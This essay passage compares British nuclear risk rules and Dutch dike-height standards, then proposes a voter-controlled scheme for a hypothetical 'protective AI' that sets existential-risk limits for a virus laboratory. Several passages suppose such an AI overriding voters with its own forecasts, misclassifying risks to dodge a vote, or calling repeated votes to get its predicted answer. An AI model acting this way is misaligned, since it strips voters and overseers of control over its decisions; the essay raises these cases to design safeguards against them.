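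By HSE's 1992 conversion, a dose of 0.02 millisieverts carries a one in a million risk of fatal cancer, the bottom of the middle band. If inspectors expect every site to get that low, the cost test no longer has any effect. The government promised that an expert panel would define the terms by June 2026 and that legislation would define "grossly disproportionate." At the end of September, Wangmo (2026) reported in *Government ‘slow walking’ on delivering nuclear regulatory overhaul* that the risk definitions were more than 90 days late.

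### The best height for a dike

The Dutch started with a calculation to decide how high their dikes should be. In February 1953 a storm surge flooded the southwest of the Netherlands and killed 1,836 people. Engineers had traditionally built dikes to withstand the highest flood on record. In *Economic Decision Problems for Flood Prevention* (1956), the mathematician David van Dantzig asked instead how high a dike should be if every height leaves some chance of a flood.

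Each extra meter costs *k* guilders and cuts the yearly chance of a flood by the same proportion, so raising the dike by *X* meters lowers that chance from *p*<sub>0</sub> to *p*<sub>0</sub>*e*<sup>−*aX*</sup>. A flood destroys property worth *V*. Future losses count for less at a rate *r*, which is the interest rate minus the growth rate of wealth. The best height minimizes the cost of building plus the expected damage in all future years:

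*kX* + *p*<sub>0</sub>*e*<sup>−*aX*</sup>*V* ÷ *r*.

At the minimum, raising the dikes slightly more would cost as much as the damage it would prevent, and the yearly chance of a flood is *rk* ÷ (*aV*). Van Dantzig's most cautious figures were *k* = 42 million guilders per meter, *V* = 10 billion guilders of property, a rate *r* of 2 percent and *a* = 2.6. These give a yearly flood chance of about 1 in 31,000, which requires raising the dikes from 4.25 meters to about 6.1. His full calculation also allowed for the slow sinking of the land, and he settled on roughly 6 meters.

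The formula calculates a tolerance level, but someone still has to choose *V*. Van Dantzig suggested multiplying the value of the property by some factor to cover human lives and the shock of a disaster. Choosing that factor, he wrote, required "a decision by the responsible authorities rather than by scientists." He added that part of the decision was already hidden in the choice of uncertain figures. Doubling *V* halves the tolerated chance of a flood but adds only 27 centimeters to the dike, so the authorities could choose a generous factor.

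Under Van Dantzig's solution, engineers return the chance of a flood to the same level each time they raise the dike. Eijgenraam's *From optimal to practical safety standards for dike-ring areas* (2009) shows that this is wrong for a growing economy. Engineers should instead keep the expected yearly loss within a range, so the tolerated chance of a flood should fall as the land behind the dike becomes more valuable.

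### Three tests for one dike

Dutch law on flood protection has combined three tests since 2017. *Fundamentals of Flood Protection*, a handbook from the Dutch flood-expert network ENW, explains how they work together.

Dutch law gives every resident behind the main dikes the same minimum protection, a yearly risk of dying in a flood of at most 1 in 100,000. The government's Delta Programme gives the same figure and sets a deadline of 2050 for reaching it. A person's risk is the chance of a flood, multiplied by the chance that a flood kills someone who is there, multiplied by the chance that they haven't left in time. In a small, deep polder, a flood might kill one in ten of the people still there. If nobody can get out, the dike may fail at most once in 10,000 years. If 90 percent can leave in time, it may fail up to once in 1,000 years.

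Officials then ran a cost-benefit analysis like van Dantzig's, valuing each death at €6.7 million. Where the analysis justified a stronger dike than the minimum protection required, they based the standard on the analysis. The minimum sets the standard for about a third of the country's 234 stretches of dike. Without the minimum, cost-benefit analysis would give people in thinly populated areas weaker dikes, because a flood there would do less total damage.

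Neither test gives extra weight to a flood that kills thousands of people at once, so officials also checked the chance of such a disaster across the whole country. Once all the dikes comply, the chance of a flood causing 10,000 deaths will be about 1 in 100,000 a year. Officials judged this low enough, but still considered the danger of mass deaths when setting the standards for six stretches of dike in the southwest.

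ENW calls the standards a political decision. The government based them on these calculations and wrote them into the Water Act. Each stretch of dike has a legal maximum chance of flooding and a lower alert value. If an inspection finds that the chance has risen above the alert value, the responsible minister must be told, and the dike's managers can start planning repairs before the chance exceeds the legal maximum. The government reviews the standards every twelve years.

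### A combined rule for the laboratory

The same pattern could work for existential risk, with each method deciding the part it suits best.

| Decision | British reactors | Dutch dikes | Protective AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest risk allowed | HSE, after public comment | Parliament | A worldwide vote |
| How far below it to go | Operators, with inspectors checking | Cost-benefit analysis | The AI's calculation, with outside experts checking |
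| Risks that people can take separately | Limits for workers | None | Each person's consent |
| When to reconsider | After inquiries | Every twelve years | Every twelve years, or when the AI predicts regret |

Suppose voters set the ceiling on existential risk at one in 10,000 a year for all human activity, including the AI's own. On Ord's estimate, today's risk is about 18 times higher. Voters also decide that no project may use more than a thousandth of the ceiling, which is 10 in 100 million a year. The AI has already reduced the risk from other activities to 40 percent of the ceiling when the virus laboratory applies to open. The laboratory expects to save 20,000 lives a year, at a risk of 50 in 100 million a year after allowing for errors in the estimate.

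That is five times the project limit, so the laboratory must improve its containment whatever the cost. Below the limit, the AI compares costs with benefits. If each of eight billion lives is valued at $10 million, removing a risk of one in 100 million is worth $800 million.

| Measure | Risk left, per 100 million | Value of the risk removed | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sealed suits and airlocks | 8 | $33.6 billion | $1 billion |
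| A second containment wall | 5 | $2.4 billion | $400 million |
| Moving to a remote island | 4 | $800 million | $2 billion |

The AI requires the suits, the airlocks and the wall. Moving the laboratory would cost 2.5 times what the move is worth, so whether the AI requires it depends on the multiplier above which a cost counts as grossly disproportionate. The laboratory must move if the multiplier is 3, but not if it is 2. The voters should therefore choose the multiplier along with the ceiling. If they choose 2, the remaining risk of 5 in 100 million amounts to 400 expected deaths a year, leaving aside smaller outbreaks. This is far fewer than the 20,000 lives saved, so the AI lets the laboratory open.

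The staff also face a 1 in 2,000 yearly risk of catching a fatal infection, but strict quarantine keeps them from passing it on. Each can decide whether the job is worth the risk, and patients can likewise decide whether to try the treatment. A designer who worried that people take dangerous jobs because they need the money could keep HSE's limit of 1 in 1,000 as a backstop.

Finally, the AI predicts what people would think of the ceiling if they knew more and had lived with it for longer. Suppose it concludes that 70 percent would come to wish they had chosen one in 100,000. It publishes the prediction and its reasons, and the voters decide again. Until then, the ceiling stays the same and the laboratory stays open. If the prediction is wrong, the result is an unnecessary vote, which does much less harm than if the AI had changed the ceiling itself.

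If the voters tightened the ceiling tenfold, the laboratory would be five times over the new project limit, and all other activities together would be four times over the new ceiling. The laboratory and the other activities would need time to comply, as the Dutch dikes did.

### When the parts disagree

Suppose another project would save a million lives a year at an existential risk of one in 100,000 a year, a hundred times the project limit. That risk amounts to 80,000 expected deaths a year among people alive today, so the project passes a cost-benefit test by more than twelve to one. The voters' limit must still prevail, because otherwise it would only be advice. HSE similarly requires operators to meet the basic standard even if this puts them out of business.

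The hard case is a step that would exceed the yearly risk limit but make the world permanently safer. The AI should have to ask the voters for an exception, because if it could grant one itself, it could override them whenever its own forecast was favorable enough.

The calculation can also be stricter than the ceiling, in which case it should prevail, as it does for Dutch dikes. But if the AI counted future generations in full, it would close the laboratory and prohibit almost everything else the voters had meant to allow.

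Voters therefore also have to decide who counts in the calculation. They could express their concern for future people by choosing a strict ceiling on risk, and count only living people in the cost test that applies below it. Longtermists would rightly object that the test then ignores most of what is at stake, but if it included future people, whoever picked their number would effectively set the tolerance level.

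When a risk can spread to other people, the ceiling set by voters overrides individual consent, but no majority should be able to make a technician take the job or a patient join the trial. Disputes will usually be about whether a risk is confined to the person who accepts it, which determines whether that person or the whole world has a say. An independent body should classify risks, because an AI trying to keep the laboratory open could avoid a vote by classifying a risk that can spread as confined.

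The AI also needs a limit on how often it can call a new vote because it predicts regret. If it could do so at any time, it might keep calling votes until people in a temporary mood gave the answer it had predicted. Allowing only one extra vote between regular reviews would prevent most of this.

### Noticing a wrong level before a catastrophe

If the AI allows too much risk, the conclusive evidence would be a catastrophe that left nobody to correct the mistake, so it has to look for smaller failures instead. Suppose it estimated the laboratory's risk by multiplying three numbers: a 1 in 1,000 chance each year that a virus escapes, a 1 in 100 chance that an escaped virus spreads worldwide, and a 1 in 200 chance that a worldwide outbreak permanently ends civilization. Their product is the 5 in 100 million.

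A thousand such laboratories should then have about one escape a year. If the first number is right, the chance of ten or more escapes in a year is about one in nine million, so ten escapes would almost certainly mean that the number is wrong. If escapes were ten times as common, the risk from these thousand laboratories alone would be five times the ceiling. The AI can run this check only if laboratories report every escape. British nuclear sites already have to report any unauthorized release of radioactivity, however small.

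Counting escapes can't test the 1 in 200, and small accidents may be a poor guide to the largest ones. In 1939 the Dutch engineer Wemelsfelder found that high tides at Hook of Holland followed a simple curve. Van Dantzig noted that the highest floods tended to lie above it, and suspected a different type of storm caused them. When his colleagues analyzed only storms that had followed certain paths, their estimate of the rise in water level that halves the chance of a flood went from 21 centimeters to 25. Over a rise of two meters, that difference alone makes an extreme flood almost three times as likely. A pandemic that ends civilization might likewise come from something that ordinary laboratory accidents never involve, such as a deliberate release.

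Near misses show whether the AI has estimated the risk correctly, but not whether people chose the right ceiling. To check that, the AI could watch how people respond to what the ceiling allows. If they repeatedly vote to close laboratories that comply with it, even after hearing the evidence, the ceiling is probably higher than they want.

An overly strict level is easier to notice, because its drawbacks show up every year. Patients die while a laboratory waits for permission, and companies can add up what they spend on each expected death they prevent. The British government, for example, notes that the country hasn't completed a commercial reactor since 1995, and blames excessive caution for part of the delay. It may be right, but a successful safety rule and an unnecessary one can both produce a long record without disasters. People would see what they lost because of the ceiling but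 not what it prevented, so they would mostly push to loosen it.

### Floods come back

The Dutch improved their flood protection after disasters. A flood in 1916 made a plan to close off the Zuyder Zee, a large inlet of the sea, more urgent, and the flood of 1953 led to the first national standards. The 1953 flood cost about 10 percent of a year's GDP, according to *Economically efficient flood protection standards for the Netherlands*, but most of the country stayed dry, and Dutch engineers closed the broken dikes before the next winter. Van Dantzig also had decades of sea-level records. Nobody has a comparable record of civilizations that ended, and a review every twelve years is useful only if people survive to carry it out.

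Van Dantzig's formula also depends on recovery. It assumes that engineers repair a broken dike within a year, after which the same risk starts again, and it treats the problem like insurance, with a fund that covers all future losses. Extinction could not be repaired, and nobody would be left to draw on the fund. Van Dantzig himself wondered whether an average loss was a suitable guide when a society faces so few comparable risks.

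Van Dantzig sketched a curve of the loss against the area flooded. The loss rises sharply once too little dry land remains to rebuild the rest, and levels off where "the whole national existence becomes impossible." He could estimate neither the chance of such a flood nor the loss from it, so he left it out of his calculation. A protective AI would have to set its limit for that part of the curve, where his method doesn't work.
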